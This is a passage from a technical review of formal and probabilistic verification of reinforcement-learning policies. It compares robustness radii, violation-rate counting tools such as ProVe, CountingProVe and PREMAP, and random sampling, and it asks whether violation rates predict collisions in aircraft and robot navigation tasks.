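Conversely, a small radius may be harmless. If a pedestrian stands directly in front of a robot, passing on the left may be as good as passing on the right. A sensible policy switches between left and right at some boundary, so its radius is almost zero close to that boundary, even though a perturbation that flips the decision there makes the outcome no worse.

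One remedy is to count only changes to an unsafe action. If U(x) is the set of actions that would be unsafe in state x, the radius becomes

ρ_U(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x′ has ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) is in U(x) }.

The set depends on the true state x rather than the perturbed observation x′, because a sensor error does not change where the pedestrian is. Bisection works as before, except that the forbidden output is now "an unsafe action" instead of "any other action". Marzari and colleagues describe a property of this kind for a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the only forbidden action is to go forward.

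This radius handles most of the cases above. The policy that always accelerates now has a radius of 0 in every state where accelerating is unsafe, and the braking policy has a radius of 0 at (1, 0), where it makes a mistake. The boundary between left and right no longer counts, because neither action is unsafe. But someone has to specify the unsafe actions, and if braking is never one of them, the policy that always brakes still has an unlimited radius. A second property that requires progress would expose this policy, as would reporting its reward next to its radius. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* takes the second approach, listing each agent's reward beside its certification rate.

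Another remedy is to weigh a change of action by how much worse the new action is. The certificate in the follow-up to Lütjens and colleagues' paper does this, so it can show that even the worst choice near a tie is almost as good as the best. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) builds a similar idea into training. It uses interval bounds to find which actions a perturbation could cause, and treats the one with the lowest estimated value as the worst case. It also gives each state a weight that grows with the difference in value between its best and worst actions.

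Using that weight alone would overstate the danger of perturbations when the robot faces a pedestrian. The state gets a high weight because going straight would be disastrous, even if perturbations can only switch the robot between left and right. Listing the actions a perturbation can cause corrects for this, if the interval bounds are tight enough to rule out going straight. Both methods rely on learned values, whereas a list of unsafe actions comes from a person who knows the task.

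Even a well-chosen radius gives only the distance to the nearest counterexample, not the number of counterexamples. Suppose errors of up to 0.35 affect both readings around (0.4, 0.5), where the radius is 0.3. An adversary who can choose the errors can make the agent accelerate every time. If the errors are instead drawn uniformly at random from the box, the agent accelerates about 2 per cent of the time.

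## Measuring robustness by the share of inputs that violate a property

Neither a SAT verdict nor a robustness radius shows whether counterexamples are rare or common. The solver returns SAT for both the braking policy and its stricter version, which accelerates only when the score is above 0.99, so the verdict cannot rank them.

### A volume instead of a verdict

The violation rate is the share of a property's input region, by volume, on which the network breaks the property:

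violation rate = vol{x : P(x) and Q(N(x))} / vol{x : P(x)}.

For the braking policy, the four combinations of ReLU states give the exact value, because the score is linear within each:

| Active ReLUs | Score | Readings where the score exceeds 0.5 | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 0% |
| First only | x₁ − x₂ | triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) | 6.25% |
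| Second only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) | 6.25% |
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 | the part with x₁ above 0.75 | 18.75% |

The policy therefore violates its property on 31.25 per cent of the box. The same calculation for the stricter version gives about 0.5 per cent, so the violation rate distinguishes the two policies.

Unlike the radius, the rate stays the same if an engineer converts an input from feet to metres, because both volumes change by the same factor. However, the rate depends on the region's limits. If the property covered only readings with x₁ of at least 0.5, the braking policy would make the same mistakes but have a rate of 62.5 per cent. Rates are therefore comparable only between policies tested on the same property.

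A network with 300 ReLUs has too many combinations of states to list, so most methods divide the input region instead. Suppose we cut the braking policy's box at x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.75. A complete verifier can prove that the agent brakes everywhere in the left half and accelerates everywhere in the right quarter, except at some points on that quarter's edge, which have no volume. In the strip between them, the agent brakes on some readings and accelerates on others, so the violation rate is between 25 and 50 per cent.

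Cutting the strip at x₂ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.75 separates a safe middle piece from two mixed squares. In each square, the border between braking and accelerating runs along a diagonal. Quartering a mixed square settles two of the quarters and leaves two mixed, so each round halves the unsettled area:

| Rounds of quartering | Mixed squares left | Range for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 25% to 37.5% |
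| 1 | 4 | 28.1% to 34.4% |
| 2 | 8 | 29.7% to 32.8% |
| 7 | 256 | 31.20% to 31.30% |

This process never ends by itself, because no finite set of boxes fits a diagonal exactly. It also takes more computation when the network has more inputs. Here the number of mixed pieces doubles each time their sides halve, but for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, it can grow sixteenfold.

### ProVe

In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020), Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli proposed the violation rate as a measure for policies and estimated it with sampled output bounds. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues replaced the samples with guaranteed bounds in a tool called ProVe.

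ProVe's properties compare the scores of actions. One property for a small robot requires the score for turning right to be lower than the score for turning left when an obstacle is within 7 centimetres on the right and every other direction is clear. Only the order of the scores matters, because the robot takes the action with the higher score.

Interval bounds can fail to prove such a comparison even when they are exact. Suppose that, for an input x between 0 and 1, turning right scores x and turning left scores x + 0.2. Left always scores higher, but the two ranges, 0 to 1 and 0.2 to 1.2, overlap. Halving the input range three times gives eight pieces of width 0.125. In the first piece, right scores at most 0.125 and left at least 0.2, so the bounds prove that left scores higher. The same is true of the other seven pieces.

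ProVe applies this idea to the whole input region:

1. It divides the region into pieces by halving the range of one input at a time.
2. It computes interval bounds on every action's score in each piece.
3. If the bounds show that the policy never chooses the forbidden action in a piece, it marks the piece as proved. If they show that the policy always chooses it, it marks the piece as violated.
4. It removes these pieces and divides the remaining ones again.
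5. It stops when nothing remains or the pieces reach a precision limit. The total volume of the violated pieces, divided by the volume of the region, is the violation rate.

Corsi and colleagues also define a safe rate, the share of the region that ProVe has proved safe. If some pieces are undecided at the precision limit, the safe and violation rates add to less than 100 per cent, and the undecided share could belong to either. For a wheeled robot, they set the limit to the precision of its laser scanner, since finer differences in distance matter little when the policy relies on that scanner.

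The bounds are crude, but the pieces are independent, so a GPU can process many at once. On 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify, an earlier tool with tighter bounds. ProVe was slower on four properties that both tools checked quickly, partly because it first has to load its data onto the GPU.

### Counting violations exactly

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute the violation rate with any complete verifier. The algorithm runs up to two queries on each piece of the region. The first looks for an input that violates the property. If the answer is UNSAT, the whole piece is safe. Otherwise, a second query reverses the condition on the output and looks for an input that satisfies the property. If that answer is UNSAT, every input in the piece is a violation. If both answers are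 SAT, the algorithm cuts the piece in half and repeats on each half.

Marzari and colleagues treat the inputs as points on a grid, which guarantees that the recursion ends. Their example is a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. A spacing of 0.01 gives 101 values for each input, or 10,201 grid points. The algorithm finds that 8,951 of these points violate the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

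The running time of exact counting rises quickly with the number of input variables. On three networks with two input variables and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. It had not finished after 24 hours on any of the networks with five or ten input variables, or on ACAS Xu. These experiments used a verifier from 2018. The algorithm accepts any complete verifier, so a faster one would help, but the algorithm would still have to run at least one query on every piece along the border between safe and unsafe inputs.

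Marzari and colleagues also proved that the counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the certificates of a yes-or-no problem in NP, such as counting the solutions of a formula. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class. Their proof reuses the construction that turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. If every input value is 0 or 1, each assignment of true and false corresponds to exactly one input, and the satisfying assignments correspond exactly to the violations. The earlier example with four variables and three clauses has 10 solutions among its 16 assignments, so the network has 10 violations among its 16 inputs. Counting violations therefore counts the formula's solutions, and Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting solutions is #P-complete.

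This argument relies on discrete inputs. With real-valued inputs, Sälzer and Lange's corrected construction accepts only the isolated points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Together these have a volume of zero whether the formula has ten solutions or none, so the volume reveals nothing about the count. A steep ramp on each input solves this:

ReLU(k(x − ½) + ½) − ReLU(k(x − ½) − ½).

When k is large, this equals 0 for nearly every x below ½ and 1 for nearly every x above it. Each assignment in the example then corresponds to a box with almost exactly one sixteenth of the total volume. Multiplying the violation rate by 16 and rounding gives the number of solutions, so computing exact volumes is at least as hard as counting solutions.

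*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) concludes that the yes-or-no verification question is no easier to answer when a network computes with discrete values instead of real numbers.

### Approximate counts and approximate maps

To address this difficulty, Marzari and colleagues proposed CountingProVe, which estimates the rate by counting exactly in only a small part of the region. It draws random violations and cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side. It then keeps one side, chosen by a coin toss, and repeats the process until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies the volume of violations in that piece by 2ˢ, because each cut removed about half of the violations.

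In the braking policy, half of the violations lie to the right of x₁ = 0.84375. If CountingProVe cuts there, doubling the volume of violations on either side gives the correct rate of 31.25 per cent. If it cuts at 0.8 instead, the right side contains violations with a volume of 0.2, which gives an estimate of 40 per cent, and the left side contains 0.1125, which gives 22.5 per cent. The average of the two estimates is still 31.25 per cent, as it is wherever the cut falls.

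That average lets CountingProVe guarantee a lower limit on the true rate. It multiplies each estimate by 2⁻ᵝ, where β is a small positive number, so the expected estimate is 2⁻ᵝ times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a single estimate exceeds the true rate is at most 2⁻ᵝ. The program makes t independent estimates and keeps the smallest, which is too high only if all of them are. The chance of this is at most 2⁻ᵝᵗ, which is less than 1 per cent for the values in the experiments, β = 0.02 and t = 350. The smallest estimate is therefore a lower limit with at least 99 per cent confidence. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit. Badly placed cuts loosen these limits but do not invalidate them.

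CountingProVe returns a number but does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe to find the regions themselves. It divides the input region as ProVe does, but runs the network on 3,500 random inputs in each piece instead of computing guaranteed bounds. It marks a piece safe if all of these inputs are safe, marks it unsafe if all are violations, and divides it further if the results are mixed.

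Sampling is attractive because guaranteed bounds can be very loose on large pieces. In a test from Corsi and colleagues' 2020 paper, the true range of an output was 0.0091 wide. Neurify's guaranteed range was 11 wide, about 1,200 times too wide, while the sampled range was 0.0063 wide, about a third too narrow. A sampled range can miss violations, so the result is no longer a proof.

The size of the sample limits how many violations ε-ProVe can miss. If more than 0.5 per cent of a piece were unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random inputs were all safe would be less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even over 10,000 pieces, the chance of any such mistake is below 0.1 per cent. Marzari and colleagues checked this by running ProVe on the 252 pieces that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for one small network. Two contained violations, in 0.03 and 0.05 per cent of their volume.

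If boxes whose sides are all at least k times the precision limit can fill the safe set exactly, ε-ProVe is also guaranteed to return pieces that cover at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe volume, where d is the number of inputs. For five inputs and k = 10, this is only 33 per cent. The guarantee does not apply to a safe set with diagonal edges, such as the braking policy's, unless a grid first turns the edges into steps.

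*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, which aims to describe the region with fewer boxes. RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and labels each by whether it produces the output of interest, such as a particular action. It then trains many small decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the input region into boxes, and RF-ProVe selects those in which every sampled input has the desired label. A box with few samples may meet this condition by chance, so RF-ProVe tests it on fresh random inputs and discards it if any has the wrong label. On a task called Lunar Lander, this test reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from 3.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The guarantee is statistical, as for ε-ProVe. In the experiments, Marzari and colleagues allowed an error of 0.5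 per cent of the returned volume at 99.9 per cent confidence.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof instead of a statistical guarantee. It takes the linear bounds that verifiers compute and solves them for the inputs. For the braking policy, one lower bound on the score over the whole box is 2x₁ − 1. This exceeds 0.5 wherever x₁ is above 0.75, so a single calculation proves that the right quarter of the box is unsafe. The upper bound, x₁ + 0.5, exceeds 0.5 wherever x₁ is above 0, so at this stage it excludes almost nothing. Splitting the box at x₁ = 0.5 gives new upper bounds that limit the violations to readings with x₁ above 0.25.

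PREMAP produces an inner region that contains only inputs with the chosen output and an outer region that contains all of them. It repeatedly divides the input region, by cutting the range of an input or splitting a ReLU, to bring the inner and outer regions closer together. The pieces can have slanted sides, so they can follow a diagonal border that boxes only approximate. Random samples help PREMAP decide which piece to divide next, but its proofs do not depend on them. PREMAP can also use the inner region to prove, for example, that the policy obeys the property on at least 90 per cent of the inputs.

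### How the methods compare

Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey reprints a comparison from the RF-ProVe paper. Each method had to describe the set of inputs for which a policy produces a given output. Coverage is the estimated share of that set that the method found, and error is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the set. The results for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, are averages over several networks. Dubins Rejoin is an aerospace control task with a more complicated policy.

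| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

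The target was 90 per cent coverage on both tasks. On Dubins Rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached it, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. On two simpler tasks, Lunar Lander and balancing a pole on a cart, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe but returned more pieces.

Most of the speed gain comes from accepting a weaker result. Exact enumeration took almost two hours on VCAS, but it found every input and gave a proof. RF-ProVe took less than a second, but it left about a tenth of the inputs undescribed and relied on samples. PREMAP is the faster option for anyone who needs a proof. It was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration because it could stop at 90 per cent coverage.

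### Random sampling

The violation rate is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region violates the property. Anyone can estimate it by running the network on random inputs and counting the violations. If p is the true rate and p̂ the share of violations among n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality states that

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Estimating the rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence means setting both t and the right-hand side to 0.01, which gives n = ln(200) / 0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. This number does not depend on how many inputs or neurons the network has, and the method works equally well for transformers and other networks that are hard to verify.

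Marzari and colleagues' own experiments show how strong this objection is. The following results are for one ACAS Xu network and property φ₂, which most of these networks violate:

| Method | Violation rate | Confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | no answer | – | stopped after 24 hours |
| CountingProVe | 0.45% to 5.01% | 99% | 246 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | at most about 3% | 99.9% | 26.9 seconds |
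| One million random inputs | 0.59% to 0.91% | 99% | 0.6 seconds |

The last range comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the published estimate of 0.75 per cent. The first two methods ran on a different computer from the others, but that cannot explain a difference between four hours and less than a second.

Marzari and colleagues name ranking policies as one purpose of counting violations, but the ranges published for CountingProVe's violation rates are too wide for that. The ranges for φ₂ on 34 ACAS Xu networks all overlap one another. Estimates from a million samples separate many of the networks, for example one with a violation rate of about 0.75 per cent from another with about 2.65 per cent.

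The #P-completeness result is consistent with this because it concerns exact counts, while sampling achieves only a small absolute error. An error of one percentage point is harmless when the rate is 30 per cent, but too large to distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Any method that always estimated the rate to within a fixed factor would have to distinguish zero from every positive rate, so it would also solve the ordinary verification problem. Marzari and colleagues note that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee such an estimate unless P equals NP.

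### What verification adds

A complete verifier can prove that no input violates the property, but sampling can never prove that the rate is zero. If n random inputs contain no violation, the rate is below about 4.6/n with 99 per cent confidence, or about 5 in a million for a million samples. Marzari and colleagues ran the complete verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on an ACAS Xu network that satisfies φ₂, and it returned UNSAT in 74 seconds. CountingProVe took more than four hours on the same network and property, and showed only that the rate was between 0 and 2.54 per cent. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to report that 100 per cent of the region was safe, but its guarantee still allows violations on up to 0.5 per cent of it. Marzari and colleagues used VeriNet, another complete verifier, to confirm that the region was safe.

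Verification also has an advantage when violation rates are very small. At the speed of the experiment above, sampling could rule out a rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence in about 46 minutes, but one in a trillion would take a month. A verifier can sometimes prove such a limit with a single query. For example, a braking policy that accelerates only when its score exceeds 0.999998 has a violation rate of about one in a million, so 26,500 random readings would probably all be safe. A verifier can prove that no reading with x₁ at or below 0.999998 gives a score that high. All violations must then have x₁ above 0.999998, which limits the rate to two in a million.

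This works well when the violations lie in one small part of the region. If they are scattered, or if the network is too large for tight bounds, the verifier may leave a large share of the region undecided and give a higher upper limit than sampling does. Sampling gives a quick estimate for policies that often break the property, and a verifier is worth running when sampling finds few or no violations.

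Verification can also locate the violations. Random sampling returns individual bad inputs, whereas PREMAP, exact enumeration and ProVe can return whole regions in which every input violates the property. A developer can use these regions in training, or to stop the policy from acting on its own when its input falls in one. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also return regions, but a small share of the inputs in them may be misclassified, so a safeguard that relies on them may miss an input on which the policy violates the property.

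### Inputs that are not equally likely

None of these methods lets the violation rate predict failures in use, because the rate ignores how often a running policy meets each state, as Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli noted in 2020. The choice of sensor can also change the rate. If a sensor reported the square of x₁ instead of x₁, the right quarter of the braking policy's box would take up almost 44 per cent of the new box, although the agent would behave identically in every situation.

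The same division into safe, unsafe and undecided pieces works for other distributions, as long as one can compute each piece's probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for inputs with Gaussian noise. They use random samples to estimate where the border between safe and unsafe inputs lies, and cut there. They then use linear bounds to prove which pieces are safe and which are unsafe, and always divide the most probable undecided piece next. The total probability of the safe pieces is a lower limit on the chance that the network behaves safely, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces is an upper limit.

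Suppose the braking policy's true reading is (0.4, 0.5) and each sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The right quarter of the box, which is unsafe, then has a probability of 0.02 per cent, and the left half and the safe middle piece of the strip together have 99.78 per cent. The chance that the agent accelerates therefore lies between 0.02 and 0.22 per cent. With uniform weights, the same pieces give a violation rate between 25 and 37.5 per cent.

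## Whether violation rates predict a policy's failures

A violation rate measures how much of an input region makes a policy choose a forbidden action, but its owner wants to know how often the policy will fail. Let V be the event that a run contains at least one violation of the property, and F the event that the run ends in failure, such as a collision. Then

Pr(F) = Pr(V) × Pr(F | V) + Pr(not V) × Pr(F | not V),

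where Pr(F | V) is the probability of failure in a run that contains a violation. The violation rate does not appear in this equation, so an argument from a low rate to few failures needs three premises:

- Coverage: the properties capture what matters, so runs without a violation rarely fail.
- Exposure: the volume of unsafe inputs tracks how often the policy meets them, so Pr(V) rises with the rate.
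- Consequence: an unsafe choice tends to lead to a failure, and does so about equally often for every policy in the comparison.

Without the last premise, even a correct count of violations can rank policies wrongly. Suppose policy A violates its property in 10 per cent of runs and half of those runs fail, while policy B violates its property in 20 per cent of runs and a tenth of those fail. If 1 per cent of each policy's other runs also fail, A fails in 5.9 per cent of all its runs and B in only 2.8 per cent, even though B's violation rate is twice as high.

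### Six aircraft policies

The most direct evidence that the rate predicts failures comes from an experiment that Corsi and colleagues published in 2021. They trained many policies on a version of the aircraft-avoidance task and checked two properties: never turn left if an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right if one is close on the right. They then compared six policies that had all reached the maximum reward:

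| Violation rate | Estimated collision rate | Collision rate divided by violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% | 0.28 |
| about 40% | 9.34% | 0.23 |
| about 30% | 8.22% | 0.27 |
| about 20% | 5.04% | 0.25 |
| about 10% | 3.71% | 0.37 |
| about 5% | 0.72% | 0.14 |

Reward could not distinguish these policies, but ranking them by violation rate gave the same order as ranking them by estimated collision rate. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of the orders matching would be 1 in 720. Their correlation is 0.98, where 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 means none.

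Corsi and colleagues' choice of policies probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is. They picked the six from a much larger set so that the violation rates would be roughly ten points apart. Spreading policies out like this tends to produce a higher correlation than we would find among policies as training normally produces them. And because there is only one policy at each level, we can't tell from the table how much collision rates vary among policies with the same violation rate. Candidates for deployment will often have violation rates much closer together than these six.

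Corsi and colleagues also computed the collision rates without simulating flights. They compared each policy's action with the correct one in a dataset of dangerous situations that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer published in 2019. A "collision" is therefore a wrong advisory in a single dangerous situation. The table compares two ways of counting wrong advisories, one over a box of inputs and one over a list of dangerous situations. This supports the exposure premise to the extent that the list resembles what aircraft meet. It does not test consequence, because an aircraft that receives a wrong advisory may receive a correct one a second later.

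Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools by speed, coverage and error, but does not test whether the tools' results predict failures. Other studies from 2022 to 2026 are relevant to the individual premises.

### Failures outside the properties

Corsi and colleagues' 2021 experiment included a network with a violation rate of zero on all 15 standard properties for the aircraft task. Its estimated collision rate was still 0.56 per cent, only slightly below the 0.72 per cent of the best of the six policies. The properties did not cover every dangerous situation, although people who knew the task well had written them.

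Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions in the complete system of aircraft and networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favoured the system. Properties such as φ₃ constrain one advisory at a time, while a collision results from a sequence of advisories and the aircraft's movements between them.

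Properties can also miss failures when they forbid harmful actions but do not require useful ones. In experiments from 2020 and 2021, Corsi and colleagues tracked how much of the input region satisfied the properties during training. The share was surprisingly high at the start, because agents that had not yet learned the task stayed still or moved around the same spot. Like the policy that always brakes, such an agent scores well without doing its job. Late in training, the share fell as a robot that was already reaching its targets learned shorter paths closer to obstacles. This change appeared in the violation rate but not in the success rate.

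Writing better properties requires detailed knowledge of the task. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to collect them automatically. Their method, also called CROP but unrelated to Wu and colleagues' framework, uses a cost signal to detect unsafe interactions during training, builds properties around them, and merges those that describe similar situations. In several robot-navigation tasks, training with the resulting violation measure gave higher returns and fewer violations than earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning. But properties collected this way can only describe dangers the agent met during training.

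### Unsafe inputs that the policy does not meet

A grid task can test exposure alone, because the other two premises hold by design for collisions. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained agents to reach a target without entering cells that contain obstacles. Four sensors report whether the neighbouring cells are blocked. The agent also receives the target's position and its own, with random noise of up to half a cell in each direction. The property is that the agent must never move towards a blocked cell. Moves always succeed, so the agent violates the property exactly when it collides with an obstacle.

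The experiment covered 25 agents, five snapshots from each of five training runs with different random seeds. Each agent ran for 500 episodes and took about 120,000 actions, and none collided. ProVe still found violations for every seed, at rates between 0.05 and 0.09 per cent.

If the 120,000 actions had used inputs drawn uniformly from the region, a violation rate of 0.09 per cent would have produced about 108 collisions. The property applies only next to an obstacle, but even if only a tenth of the actions took place there, about 11 collisions would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 50,000. The table gives the rates without a unit, but the paper defines the measure as a percentage. If 0.09 were a fraction, the expected number of collisions would be a hundred times larger. In either case, the tests missed the violations because the agents did not visit the states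 where they occur.

Running the policy failed to find violations even though about one input in a thousand was unsafe, probably because an agent that has learned its task keeps to a small part of the input space. Random search over the inputs would have found violations easily, so the result does not seem to show verification outperforming random search, which is how Corsi and colleagues present it.

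Agents trained from five seeds with the same settings had similar success rates, but their unsafe inputs also clustered in different parts of the grid. Within a single training run, a part of the grid that was almost free of violations after 440 updates had some of the highest concentrations after 500. A map of one policy's violations is therefore little help in predicting where the next version's violations will be or how often that version will encounter them.

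Larger networks had higher violation rates. The following averages come from the four best policies of each size:

| Hidden layers | Grid | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 neurons | 0.09% | 1.69% |
| 4 layers of 128 | 0.12% | 2.14% |
| 4 layers of 256 | 0.17% | 2.52% |
| 6 layers of 256 | 0.20% | 4.59% |

Corsi and colleagues suggest that small networks may be preferable for safety-critical tasks. That advice depends on how often a policy meets the inputs on which it violates a property, because networks of all sizes had similar success and collision rates in ordinary tests. The choice of activation function made no consistent difference.

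### Inputs that cannot occur

Volume can be even more misleading when a policy has a memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and uses it as an input to every decision. Only some combinations of these numbers can result from a real history of observations and actions, but a uniform measure counts all of them.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on agents that cross grids of three sizes. They recorded the memory values that occurred during training and used them to train a classifier that judges whether a given value can occur in a given state. They then drew a million random memory values, discarded those that the classifier rejected, which was about seven in eight, and counted how often the policy chose an action that leads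 to a collision. The figures are averages over ten policies per grid:

| Grid | Violation rate over all memory values | Violation rate over values judged possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

The policies for the smallest grid look worst when all memory values are counted, but when only possible values are counted, the policies for the 8 × 8 grid violate the property more than nine times as often as those for the smallest. The rates over possible values agree with the slower, exact calculations that finished, which gave 1.44 per cent for the smallest grid and 13.01 per cent for the middle one.

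The filter can only be as good as the histories the agent produced in training, and its mistakes add to the uncertainty of the estimate. For the largest grid, the guaranteed error is 2.61 percentage points, more than three times the estimated rate. Although the filter removes inputs that cannot occur, the measure still treats all possible memory values as equally likely, regardless of how often they occur.

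### Is the rate an upper bound?

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues claimed that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence came from CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Over 10,000 episodes, the trained policy rarely reached the states in which it violated its property. A year earlier, they had written, more cautiously, that the rate is usually "an upper or lower bound".

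The braking policy shows that violation rates do not always predict a policy's failures. It wrongly accelerates on 31.25 per cent of its box. If it runs in surroundings where x₁ is always above 0.8, its score exceeds 0.5 at every reading, so it accelerates at every step and all of its decisions are wrong. If x₁ always stays below 0.5, it never accelerates and none of its decisions are wrong. The violation rate is the same in both cases.

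A weaker statement is true. If the policy meets no part of the region more than c times as often as uniform sampling would, then

share of visited inputs that violate ≤ c × violation rate.

A policy that evenly visits only readings with x₁ above 0.8 has c = 5, since those readings make up a fifth of the box. The bound is then 156 per cent, which is uninformative. With more inputs, c can be much larger. If a robot has 15 distance sensors and each reading stays within half of its range, the visited inputs fill at most 1/32,768 of the region's volume, so c is at least 32,768. A violation rate of 2 per cent is then compatible with any number of unsafe decisions, including none.

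The bound also applies to single decisions, and a run contains many. If each of 250 steps independently had a 0.09 per cent chance of a violation, about 20 per cent of runs would contain at least one. A violation rate cannot bound failures that the checked properties leave out, such as the wrong advisories from the network that satisfied all 15 aircraft properties.

There is still reason to expect the violation rate to overestimate failures in many cases. Training corrects mistakes in states that the agent visits often, because those mistakes reduce its reward. The remaining mistakes are more likely to be in states it rarely visits, as in CartPole and the grid task. This holds only while the environment resembles the training environment and nobody manipulates the observations.

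### What happens after an unsafe choice

The 2024 study by Corsi and colleagues also tested robots that navigate without a map. Each robot receives 15 distances from a laser scanner and the direction and distance of its target, and chooses a speed and a rate of turn. Five policies came from the training algorithm PPO and four from another called TD3. Every policy ran from ordinary starting points and also from states close to the violations that ProVe had found for it:

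| Training | Violation rate | Success rate | Collisions, ordinary starts | Collisions, starts near violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.4% | 95% | 2% | 23% |
| PPO | 1.9% | 94% | 1% | 17% |
| PPO | 2.8% | 94% | 2% | 21% |
| PPO | 2.1% | 98% | 1% | 20% |
| PPO | 0.8% | 95% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3 | 6.5% | 98% | 2% | 34% |
| TD3 | 1.0% | 96% | 1% | 12% |
| TD3 | 2.1% | 95% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3 | 4.5% | 98% | 1% | 26% |

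Starting near a violation made collisions about ten to twenty-six times as common. Those starting points might have been difficult for any robot, so as a control, Corsi and colleagues placed the other four PPO policies near the first one's violations. These four collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs. The extra collisions therefore came from each policy's own mistakes, which is good evidence that violations cause failures.

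Violations do not always cause collisions, however. About four in five of the PPO runs that began near a violation ended without a collision. In the grid task, where every violation is a collision, only 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of starts near violations led to one, so many of these starts probably never led to an unsafe input. The experiments therefore do not show how often a robot collides after making a forbidden choice.

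The table can also show whether policies with higher violation rates fail more often. The correlation between violation rate and collisions near violations is about 0.07 over the five PPO policies and 0.99 over the four TD3 policies. With so few policies, the same underlying relationship could have produced both values. Their standard 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from −0.86 to 0.90 for PPO and from 0.66 to almost 1 for TD3. The PPO policies also differ little in violation rate, and their collision figures have uncertainties of 2 to 4 points, about as large as the differences between those figures. Pooling all nine policies gives a correlation of 0.88, which drops to 0.69 without the single TD3 policy that has a violation rate of 6.5 per cent.

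Even a well-established correlation between the violation rate and collisions near violations would not show that the rate predicts failures in use. Those collisions measure how dangerous the unsafe regions are when a run starts there, not how often the policy reaches them. Part of the correlation may also be automatic, because a policy with more unsafe inputs is likely to have more of them near any given violation.

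Ordinary runs would be the better test, but their collision rates are too similar to rank these policies. All nine collided in 1 or 2 per cent of runs, with uncertainties of up to 1.5 points, although their violation rates differed by a factor of eight. Success rates vary more, but their correlation with the violation rate is inconsistent. It is −0.04 for the PPO robots and 0.84 for the TD3 robots, so the TD3 policies with more violations tended to reach their targets more often. In the grid task, it is −0.97 over the five seeds, although the unsuccessful runs all ended in endless loops, which the property does not cover. Each group has only four or five policies, so none of these correlations is reliable, but the results do not support using the violation rate as a general substitute for success or collision rates.

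Verification results are more closely connected to failure when the verifier analyses whole runs. *VESPA* (2026) examined decision-tree policies and divided their possible starting states into regions. For 2,737 regions, it could not prove that the agent reaches its goal, and simulation found a run that missed the goal in 2,698 of them (98.6 per cent). This analysis needs a model of the environment, whereas a violation rate needs only the network and a property.

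### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

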